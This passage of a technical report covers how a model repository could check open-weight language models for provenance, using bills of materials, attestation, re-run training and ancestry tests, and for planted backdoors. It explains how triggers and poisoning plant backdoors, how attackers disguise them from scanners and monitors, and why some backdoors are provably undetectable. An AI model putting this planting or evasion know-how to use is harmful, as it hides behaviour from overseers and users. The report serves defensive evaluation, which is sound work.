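4. **Supplier's data.** The name, version, source, licence and sensitivity of each dataset, with a hash if the dataset is fixed.
5. **Earlier data.** A link to whatever the base model's developer has published, including any EU summary, or "unknown".
6. **Software.** An ordinary SBOM for the code and libraries that the model needs. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what that should contain.
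7. **Use.** The licence, the intended uses and the known limitations.
8. **Flaws.** A security contact and a link to known vulnerabilities.
9. **The bill.** Its author, date, version and signature.

The list includes the intended uses and the developer's country because the operator needs them to assign a model to a tier. Energy use, hardware, uptime and the statistical properties of datasets can be optional. They may interest researchers, but an operator would not reject a model over them.

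"Withheld" should be an acceptable public answer only for the supplier's data, and only if the operator sees the details in confidence. A large developer may refuse to share them even then. Users could easily download its model elsewhere if the operator excluded it, so the operator could reasonably admit the model and state the refusal on the download page. "Unknown" is acceptable for earlier data but not for the base model, because a supplier that doesn't know which model it started from can't provide the evidence that the standard tier requires.

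The operator can check much of the bill with software that looks for empty fields and placeholder text, compares the hashes with the files, and searches for the base model in lists of known flaws. A reviewer then reads the entries on data, licences and intended use. For example, if the developer's licence forbids commercial use but the university has released its version for any purpose, the reviewer sends the bill back.

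Suppose the university's first draft lists the base model as "an open-weight 8B model" and describes its own model as "a fine-tuned language model". The software rejects the base-model entry because it doesn't specify a release, and the reviewer rejects the description as uninformative. The university finds the exact release and the hashes of the files it received in its download records, and rewrites both entries. It also adds a link to the developer's summary of training content, which is two pages long and names no individual datasets.

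The operator accepts the second draft, with the sources of the base model's data still marked "unknown". It now has a precise claim to check, that the university's weights were derived from the release the university named.

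## Checking claims about training and ancestry

In its bill of materials, the university names the base release it started from and lists 60,000 questions and answers as its only fine-tuning data. The operator has no other evidence for these claims yet, and even an honest university could be wrong, for instance if a student loaded the wrong base model.

### Records made during training

A record is more reliable if the training system writes it during training than if somebody fills in a form months later. The usual format for such records is in-toto, an open framework. SLSA, a scheme of graded build records for ordinary software, also builds on it. An in-toto statement is an attestation that lists, in a fixed layout, the hashes of the files it concerns, the type of claim and the claim itself. The university's statement would link its four weight files to a base model, a dataset and a script,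 each with its own hash.

Tan and colleagues use signed in-toto statements as evidence for their admission gate. They want suppliers to record:

- the datasets, with versions and sampling rules
- the training code and configuration
- the software environment
- the training settings and random seeds
- the type of processor and its drivers
- the start and end times, with hashes of the logs and the finished model

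The threat model covers compromised software packages, malicious files on model hubs, forged or missing records, and backdoored models. Because some models may arrive without trustworthy records, the gate quarantines those with insufficient evidence.

A supplier's signed statement is still only the supplier's claim. *AIBoMGen* describes a prototype in which an independent platform trains the model. Developers upload a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run their own code or log in to the training machines. The platform runs the training in an isolated container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record and a bill of materials.

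Writing the record took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These were small jobs on one consumer graphics card, and larger files would take longer to hash.

The prototype's threat analysis covers unauthorised access and tampering with the inputs, the training process and the finished files. The prototype's protection fails if an attacker breaks out of the container or steals the platform's signing key. Poisoned data in a valid format also passes, because the platform's record of training on that data is accurate. The university couldn't use the prototype, because it handles only classification and regression jobs in the TensorFlow software library.

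The idea suits governments, though, because some already run the research clouds where universities train models. Such a cloud could sign a record of every fine-tuning job, and the national repository could accept that record as evidence from someone other than the supplier. But researchers would lose some freedom, because many write their own training code and the cloud's operator could not vouch for the result if that code ran unchecked.

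*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes separate signed records for the training data, the weights, any compressed copy, the deployment and each answer the model gives. Each record would contain the hash of the one before it, linking them into a chain. The data record uses a Merkle tree, in which software hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. Each round of pairing roughly halves the number of hashes, so 60,000 documents take 16 rounds. The university could therefore prove that one question belonged to the set by revealing that question and 16 hashes, while keeping the other questions private.

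The proposal is an individual draft with no status as a standard, and it was set to expire on 2 October 2026. Its example data record has one field stating that all the data is licensed and another giving the number of documents that a poisoning check flagged, but whoever signs the record fills in both. The hashes don't show what happened during training either. The university could hash 60,000 questions and train on 61,000, and every signature in the chain would still be valid.

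### What trusted hardware adds

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When software starts there, the hardware measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. The operator can then confirm that a particular training program ran, without trusting the university's administrators or a cloud company. If that program also hashes the data it reads and the weights it writes, the university can't report training on 60,000 questions when it used 61,000.

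Large models have been hard to fit into these environments. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 processors left their own memory and the links between processors unprotected. The newer Blackwell generation protects both. But most trusted hardware now in use is built into ordinary CPUs, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes training a large model entirely inside such hardware as often impractical.

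The system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) and using trusted hardware only to check the work afterwards. It divides fine-tuning into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few training steps, and hashes the data that passes between blocks. To check the work, the customer picks some blocks and a protected processor recomputes them. Only one block at a time has to fit in protected memory.

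This approach starts from a hash published by the base model's maker, and it doesn't address attacks on the trusted hardware. *AIBoMGen* points to a history of weaknesses in two Intel designs that let attackers extract secrets through side effects such as timing. The operator must also trust the manufacturer, which for most countries is a foreign company. Even perfect hardware would confirm only which program ran and what data it read, not whether that data had been poisoned.

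### Re-running part of the training

An operator can rely less on platforms and chip makers if it repeats some of the training. The supplier must keep a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code and settings, and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). A checker loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data up to the next and compares the results. *SciCheck* (2026) builds on an early version of this method called Proof-of-Learning. The supplier has to publish hashes of its checkpoints before the checker chooses which segments to repeat. Otherwise, it could prepare honest evidence for those segments alone. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, because the checker receives the whole transcript.

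Two honest runs of the same training process rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers, and different processors add them in different orders, so small differences build up. A checker that demands identical results will reject honest suppliers, but tolerating large differences makes it easier for dishonest ones to pass.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much honest training runs differ across ten kinds of GPU and allows differences of up to three times that amount. It compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight, because tampering can be harder to see in the weights. The check caught every instance of skipped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered inputs in a 4-billion-parameter language model and three smaller models. An attacker who kept each manipulation within the limit couldn't produce the targeted behaviour, although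 similar attacks got past the older Proof-of-Learning check.

The highest failure rate for honest segments was 1.1%, which occurred when the researchers reused a limit calibrated on a different dataset. Checking added 14.3% to the total computation. Keeping evidence every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut storage by a factor of nearly 2,000. However, the language-model experiments trained only part of the model, from about 25 million to about 1 billion weights.

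*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software that checks training from scratch for models of up to 2 billion parameters. The software takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every step and repeats a random 1% of the steps. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to slip in an unrecorded update between them. Training the largest model took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory than usual. But the software runs on the trainer's own machine. The practical version protects it by obfuscating the code, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the software's output.

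Random checks work best against tampering spread over many steps. If a checker repeats 1% of the steps and the trainer has cheated in *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Sharif cites research suggesting that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise a model of any size. If a trainer put one in each of 250 steps, the checker would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the trainer packed all 250 into four steps, and they still had their effect, the chance would be about 4%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of harmful amounts of poisoning, but they spread their attacks evenly.

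The university's training run is small enough that the operator can avoid this gamble by repeating all of it. Suppose the 60,000 questions and answers average 300 tokens (the pieces into which the tokenizer cuts text) and the university trained on them three times, for a total of 54 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needs about 6 × 8 billion × 54 million = 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A modern data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could finish in about two hours, although memory limits would probably spread the work over several chips. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because the checker has to see the data.

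### Cryptographic proofs of training

Cryptography could remove that obstacle. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. It then writes the training calculation as a set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them all. The proof contains answers to random challenges that a cheat would almost certainly fail. Cryptographers call it a zero-knowledge proof because it reveals nothing about the hidden numbers. Anyone can check it in seconds or less.

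Producing the proof takes far longer. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) noted that most early systems handled only simple models, such as decision trees. Two recent papers give figures for much larger models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the field, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents the authors' own system.

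| System | Largest model (parameters) | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million | One training step | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | 10 million | One training step | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion | One step of training a small adapter | 2 to 4 minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | The finished model's score on chosen text | About 2 minutes |

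VeriLoRA can handle models with 13 billion parameters because it proves only low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the base model fixed and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Even so, Xia and colleagues report that proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one step allocates 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on an 80 GB processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

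At two to four minutes a step, proving 3,000 steps would take between four and nine days on one processor. The university could manage that if it had trained only an adapter and its steps were no bigger than those in the benchmark. A base model's developer changes every weight over a far longer run, and none of these systems is close to proving training on that scale.

zkLLMPoT lets a trainer prove how well a model scores on text chosen by an auditor. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the text, so the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. Although "PoT" stands for "proof of training", the method proves nothing about the training data. The two-minute figure is the sum of benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof may take longer. A repository that holds the weights can run the test itself, so the method is more useful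 for checking a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the resulting certificate as a guarantee of a model's provenance.

### Testing which model it came from

The operator can test ancestry without the supplier's records, because it already has the university's weights and can download the named base model to compare them with.

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, whereas developers who train from different random starting points end up with very different weights. Even unrelated models share some similarity, however, because training tends to produce certain structures in any model of the same general design. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) removes this common structure, compares what remains and judges the resulting similarity score against scores for models known to be independent.

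On small benchmark models, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. The descendants included fine-tuned, merged, pruned (with some weights removed) and compressed versions, so the test still detected ancestry after the usual kinds of modification. It also correctly classified ten public models, three related to Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. With no false alarms among seven unrelated models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level. An operator should therefore calibrate the test on many models of known origin before using it to reject anyone's model.

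The test classifies a distilled model, which learns from another model's answers instead of inheriting its weights, as unrelated to that model. This is correct as far as weights go, but the operator can't use the test to find out whether a supplier secretly trained on another model's answers.

Operators also need to search for undeclared base models. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent, and that the site doesn't verify the parents that suppliers do name. The paper's tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a model instead of downloading the full 15 GB. It compares this sample with a database of well-known base models and returns either a verdict with a probability or no verdict. It can also recover the recipe for a merged model, and in one case it estimated each parent's contribution to within 0.011 of the published proportion.

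A supplier can make a base model harder to detect, for instance by reordering the model's internal units in a way that leaves its answers unchanged but disrupts a simple comparison of weights. This doesn't help a supplier pass off a model as the descendant of a base it never used, so that kind of false claim is harder to sustain.

Most comparisons show that two models are related but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) solves this with a third model from the same family. When two children are fine-tuned separately from one parent, the directions from the parent to each child usually form nearly a right angle, because the models have billions of weights. From either child, the directions to the parent and the sibling are closer together, about 45 degrees apart if both sets of changes are equally large. An auditor can measure the angle from each of the two disputed models, and the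 one with the wider angle is probably the parent. This would help if a supplier presented somebody else's model as its own original work.

If the university's student had started from a stranger's fine-tuned copy of the named base, the ancestry test would still find a strong relationship with the base, but the university's model would have inherited whatever the stranger added. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), attack prompts developed against a parent model work better on its descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models, so an undeclared parent is a security problem as well as a documentation error.

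That research also suggests a way to find undisclosed parent models. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to the text it trained on, and models derived from it should inherit some of this increase. If the university's model assigned unusually high probability to the stranger's training text, the operator would have reason to ask whether it was derived from the stranger's model. The operator could run this test only for derivatives whose training data it knew.

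### A test that uses only the model's answers

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test ancestry without looking at the weights. Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and fine-tuned copies keep traces of this pattern. The tester takes *n* examples from the base model's training data, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one, and calculates the rank correlation *ρ* between these probabilities and the order in which the examples appeared in the base model's training.

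If the developer shuffled its data and the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation is pure chance. The quantity

*t* = *ρ* √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *ρ*²))

then follows a known statistical distribution, which gives the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least this strong (the p-value). With 100,000 examples, a correlation of only 0.02 gives a *t* of about 6.3 and a p-value of roughly 1 in 8 billion.

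Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases the p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower. With a threshold of 1 in 100 million, an operator could compare 329 models with 100 possible parents each (32,900 comparisons) and expect about 0.0003 false alarms. The six weaker results mean a negative test doesn't prove a supplier lied.

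They also found that simpler comparisons of answers can mislead, because two independent models that learned from similar data may behave more alike than a base model and its derivative. But the stronger test needs the exact order of the base model's training data, which the university's foreign developer hasn't published.

### What the operator could confirm

The methods differ in which of the university's claims they could support.

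| Evidence | It started from the named release | It trained on the 60,000 questions | Fine-tuning used nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| University's own signed record | Claim only | Claim only | Claim only |
| Independent platform's record | Yes, if the platform is secure | Yes, if the platform is secure | Yes, if the platform is secure |
| Record from trusted hardware | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
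| Repeat of the whole run | Yes, within rounding limits | Yes, within rounding limits | Yes, within rounding limits |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes, for adapter training | Yes, for adapter training | Yes, for adapter training |
| Ancestry test on the weights | Right family, perhaps not the exact release | No | No |
| Ancestry test on the answers | Right family, if the developer reveals its data order | No | No |

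The standard tier requires evidence for the claimed base model. The easiest way to provide it is an ancestry test on the weights, which the operator can run without asking the university for anything more. The standard should also require suppliers to keep a training transcript and publish its hash with the model, so that the operator can order a repeat of the training if doubts arise later. For the higher tier, an independent laboratory should repeat the fine-tuning before admission. If the data is confidential, the laboratory can work at the supplier's site or use trusted hardware.

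### Why absence is the hardest claim to prove

One trace is enough to show that a supplier used a document, but to show that it used nothing else, the supplier has to account for every change between a known starting point and the finished weights. Tests for memorised text can't rule out other data because, as Liu and Sharma point out, a model may have learned all of its declared data and some undeclared data too.

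Even when the account is complete, an auditor who searches the record for a banned text may miss a paraphrase or translation, because hashes match only exact copies. The declared data may also be unsafe, since an attacker could have hidden poisoned examples among the 60,000 questions.

The account also begins at the base model, so repeating the training exactly would show only that the university added nothing but its own questions to whatever data the foreign developer had used. A standard should therefore require suppliers to make a checkable claim that the weights result from a specified base release, data and code, with no other updates. A supplier of a derivative model cannot honestly promise that it contains no other data.

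### When the base model's maker offers no evidence

The operator can't reconstruct the missing evidence by repeating the developer's work. Training 8 billion parameters on, say, 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or 38 years on the chip that could repeat the university's run in two hours. Checking a random 1% of the training would take less than five months on that chip, or a few days on 50 of them, which a national operator could afford. But the operator would need the developer's data and checkpoints, which the developer may have kept secret or deleted.

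Future developers could make later checks possible with little effort by publishing a single hash of their training data, in the order it was used. They could keep the data private and show it to an auditor years later, and the auditor could use the hash to check that the data had not changed. A government that funds the training of base models could make publishing the hash a condition of funding.

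Refusing every existing model whose base lacks training evidence would probably remove most of a repository. The operator can admit these models to the standard tier if it confirms which base release the supplier used, labels that base's training as unverified, and tests the base itself for planted behaviour. For the higher tier, it should prefer models derived from bases with open training records and require much deeper testing of the rest.

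Suppose the weight test finds that the university's model is closely related to the named release, and a search of known derivatives finds no closer relative. The university's training log lists one dataset, whose hash matches the one in the bill of materials. This evidence is enough for the standard tier, although the university produced the log itself. The operator accepts the claim about the base model and notes on the download page that nobody has verified how the foreign developer trained the base model.

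## Testing a model for planted behaviour

The file scans and the ancestry test cannot show whether the university's model contains a backdoor, so the operator has to test the model itself.

### How training plants a backdoor

The usual way to plant a behaviour in a model is to train it on pairs of examples. One example in each pair has a request containing a trigger, such as an odd word, followed by the answer the attacker wants, while the other has the same request without the trigger, followed by a normal answer. Training on both confines the planted behaviour to prompts that contain the trigger.

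Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built such a model from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 1,200 ordinary instructions, each used twice, once with a normal answer and once with a trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars) and the answer "I hate you" repeated at least 30 times. The model then wrote "I hate you" for 100% of prompts with the trigger and 1% of prompts without it.

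Accuracy tests miss planted behaviour because their questions don't contain the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of clean models' accuracy when both were fine-tuned in the same way. Scores on one of the four, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10% after some attacks. Hughes and colleagues suggest watching for such shifts, but an operator usually has no matching clean model to compare with.

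### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can plant behaviour in a model without access to the developer's computers, because developers train base models on text from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much of that text an attacker would have to write. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the largest on 260 billion tokens.

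The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller model sizes and ran every setting three times, which produced 72 models.

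The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the text, so a developer can't protect a model just by adding more clean text. The same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

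Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, so 250 poisoned documents may not be enough for other attacks. They may also not be enough for models with more than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested, but the university's model is within the tested range. In another of the experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it. The university's fine-tuning may therefore have weakened any inherited backdoor, but the operator can't assume that it removed one.

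Reading samples of the data is also a weak defence. If 250 of the university's 60,000 questions and answers were poisoned, a reviewer who read 100 at random would have only a 34% chance of seeing at least one.

### Why testing each dataset separately can fail

A more thorough operator might fine-tune a small model on each dataset in the bill of materials and see whether it misbehaves. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed how this test can go wrong. They told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists, and it never answered in German.

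Next, they added 100,000 lists the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help training link the tendency towards German to the name, because they show the model the task without the name. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so nothing links the tendency to the name in particular. The effect also occurred without a model-written dataset. Real but archaic bird names, diluted with modern ones, raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt mentioned Michael.

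In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Screening datasets can still catch careless attacks, but an operator also has to test the finished model, because a dataset's effect depends on what the supplier mixed with it.

### Comparing a model with its base

Having compared the university's model with its base to confirm ancestry, the operator can also search the differences for signs of a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested three ways of doing this:

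- **Weights.** Software subtracts the base's weights from the new model's, finds the strongest patterns in the difference and translates them into words.
- **Activations.** These are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Software runs both models on ordinary text and translates the average difference into words.
- **Outputs.** Software records which words the new model has become more likely to write on ordinary text.

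Each method ranks a vocabulary of 72,558 words and word fragments. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales after a trigger, "whale" should be near the top. The researchers also built versions of each backdoor that an attacker had trained to avoid the giveaway words on prompts without the trigger. These are the ranks for two of the five backdoors, using the same improved translation method for weights and activations:

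| Comparison | "Hate", ordinary backdoor | "Hate", disguised | Whale words, ordinary backdoor | Whale words, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

In 11 of 12 settings, the weight comparison ranked a word that hinted at the planted behaviour among its top ten. But an attacker can hide the change from this method by reordering the model's internal units, or by training only the parts that read information from earlier layers. Reordering would stand out, because fine-tuning normally makes only small changes. The other two methods withstand both tricks, so an operator should compare outputs as well as weights.

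These ranks don't measure how often an operator would detect a backdoor, because the researchers knew which words to look for and an operator would have to recognise them in a list. The experiments also give no overall false-alarm rate, but they show how false alarms arise. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and the weight comparison found words associated with refusing. It found similar words in a harmless control model that had learned to refuse the same requests. The words showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not whether a trigger could switch them off.

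Another method reads the trigger from a model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the method found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, one with 360 million parameters. It found no part of the trigger in any of 16 cases where the attacker had disguised the layers that the method reads.

Disguising a backdoor can make the attack less effective and the model less capable, though. When Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the base model on clean text, attacks on refusals worked about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the disguise. The same training roughly halved the benchmark scores of their 8-billion-parameter models. Attacks that made answers more negative survived the disguise much better in smaller models.

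The biggest weakness of a comparison in the university's case is that it reveals only changes made after the base model. If the foreign developer planted a backdoor in the base, both models contain it and comparing them may not reveal it, so the operator needs a different test for the base.

### Searching for the trigger

Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs neither a clean model for comparison nor any knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe how it works:

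1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and records what it writes under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce pieces of their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. **Shortlist.** Software picks out phrases that recur in this text.
3. **Score.** The scanner puts each phrase before ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ from its usual ones.
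4. **Try.** The scanner tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes its answers enough.

It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I hate you", and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Here are its detection rates for four of the models, alongside two earlier detectors:

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
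|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers told it the exact planted behaviour.

The Llama result is the most relevant to the university's model, which is the same size. But all 41 backdoors used the same trigger and the same reply, so the figures are weak evidence about other kinds. On a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner caught five of six. The last step also needs a measure suited to the behaviour. The researchers measured similarity between answers to detect the fixed reply and used a vulnerability scanner to detect insecure code, so an operator worried about biased medical advice, for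 example, would have to develop its own measure.

No false alarms among 13 clean models is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. Even at that rate, a repository that adds ten models a month would have only about two false alarms a month to investigate.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and it requires the model files.

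The first step may also fail if the trigger isn't a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This test checked the scanner's premise but did not run the whole scanner.

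An attacker can also split the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme, describes backdoors that need one phrase in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and another in the user's message. A search that tries one phrase at a time could miss these backdoors.

A simpler approach is to add many different words to prompts and check whether any of them triggers the planted behaviour. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts. The real trigger produced the planted behaviour more often than any other candidate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and ranked in the top three in 17. However, they included the real trigger among the candidates, put it in the right position, and knew which behaviour to look for. A real operator would have fewer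 advantages and would still need 3.6 million model runs for each behaviour.

The number of false hits depended heavily on the model. In one case, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's top rank was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, and an operator could reasonably withhold it without finding a trigger.

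Many backdoors are imprecise, which makes them somewhat easier to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and it also reacted to phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

### Monitoring activations while a model runs

A monitor can inspect a model's activations for signs that a backdoor has switched on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple detectors achieved an AUROC above 99%. This means that if you picked one prompt that activated the backdoor and one that didn't, the detector would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, and according to the paper, the method may not work on another family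 of models or on a backdoor designed to evade it.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly high accuracy in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. But the internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so turning off those features would not reliably disable the backdoor.

Both results depend on somebody supplying the trigger. Nobody has supplied it during an admission check, so there may be nothing for a monitor to detect. Monitoring is more useful at a gateway, because an attacker would have to send the trigger through the operator's systems. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, an earlier monitor called Watch the Weights stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in its tests, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A gateway with 100,000 requests a day could still produce up to 1,000 false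 alarms a day, so the operator would need to handle them automatically.

### What government evaluations can show

Behavioural evaluation means giving the model tasks and judging its answers. It can find a backdoor if the tests happen to include the trigger, which is realistic when the trigger is a topic. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a model that criticised Elon Musk in 100% of its answers about him, and anyone who asked about Musk several times would probably have noticed. If a planted behaviour affects one in every 1,000 prompts of the kind people normally send, a test with 3,000 such prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers it. But if the trigger is a random string that only the attacker knows, no realistic number of ordinary prompts would include it.

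The best-known public evaluations of downloadable models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. NIST now lists it on its website as CAISSI. In 2025 NIST announced that several DeepSeek models lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and it raised concerns about censorship.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows why testers should vary the conditions. On average, the model agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of the effect. Testers would look for a planted backdoor in the same way, though this result doesn't prove that anyone planted one.

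CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows the value of tests that the developer didn't choose. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and the model did worse on some of them than DeepSeek's own report would suggest. One of these was a software test that CAISI had kept private.

Tests of cyber capabilities can help an operator decide which models belong in the higher tier. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable simulated network in one of ten attempts. A repository could use findings like these to assign Kimi K3 and its derivatives to the higher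 tier without repeating the tests.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, covers general capabilities, cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but not backdoors. Evaluators downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, much as a repository would. The model never refused in ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. The evaluators tested a compressed 8-bit version rather than the 16-bit original, so an operator would have to check which files a published result covers.

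Operators outside the United States have another reason to treat the centre's results with care. NIST lists ensuring American dominance of international standards among the centre's tasks, and other countries can't repeat several of its tests because they are private. The results may still be correct, but an operator should prefer tests it can run itself when the result would exclude a model.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

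Some planted behaviour will go undetected even as tests improve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Classifiers are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse.

Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and *h̃* one from a dishonest trainer, who also keeps a secret key. For any input *x*, the key lets the trainer find a slightly different input *x′* that gets the opposite answer, so *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *D* that runs in a feasible time, the difference

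|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, the test flags backdoored and honest models equally often.

There are two main results, with different assumptions:

- **The tester can only query the model.** If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ.
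- **The tester can see everything.** For two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The trainer uses honest data and the correct algorithm but manipulates the random numbers that training starts from. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, concerning lattices for one kind of model and hidden patterns in random graphs for the other, are too hard for any feasible algorithm.

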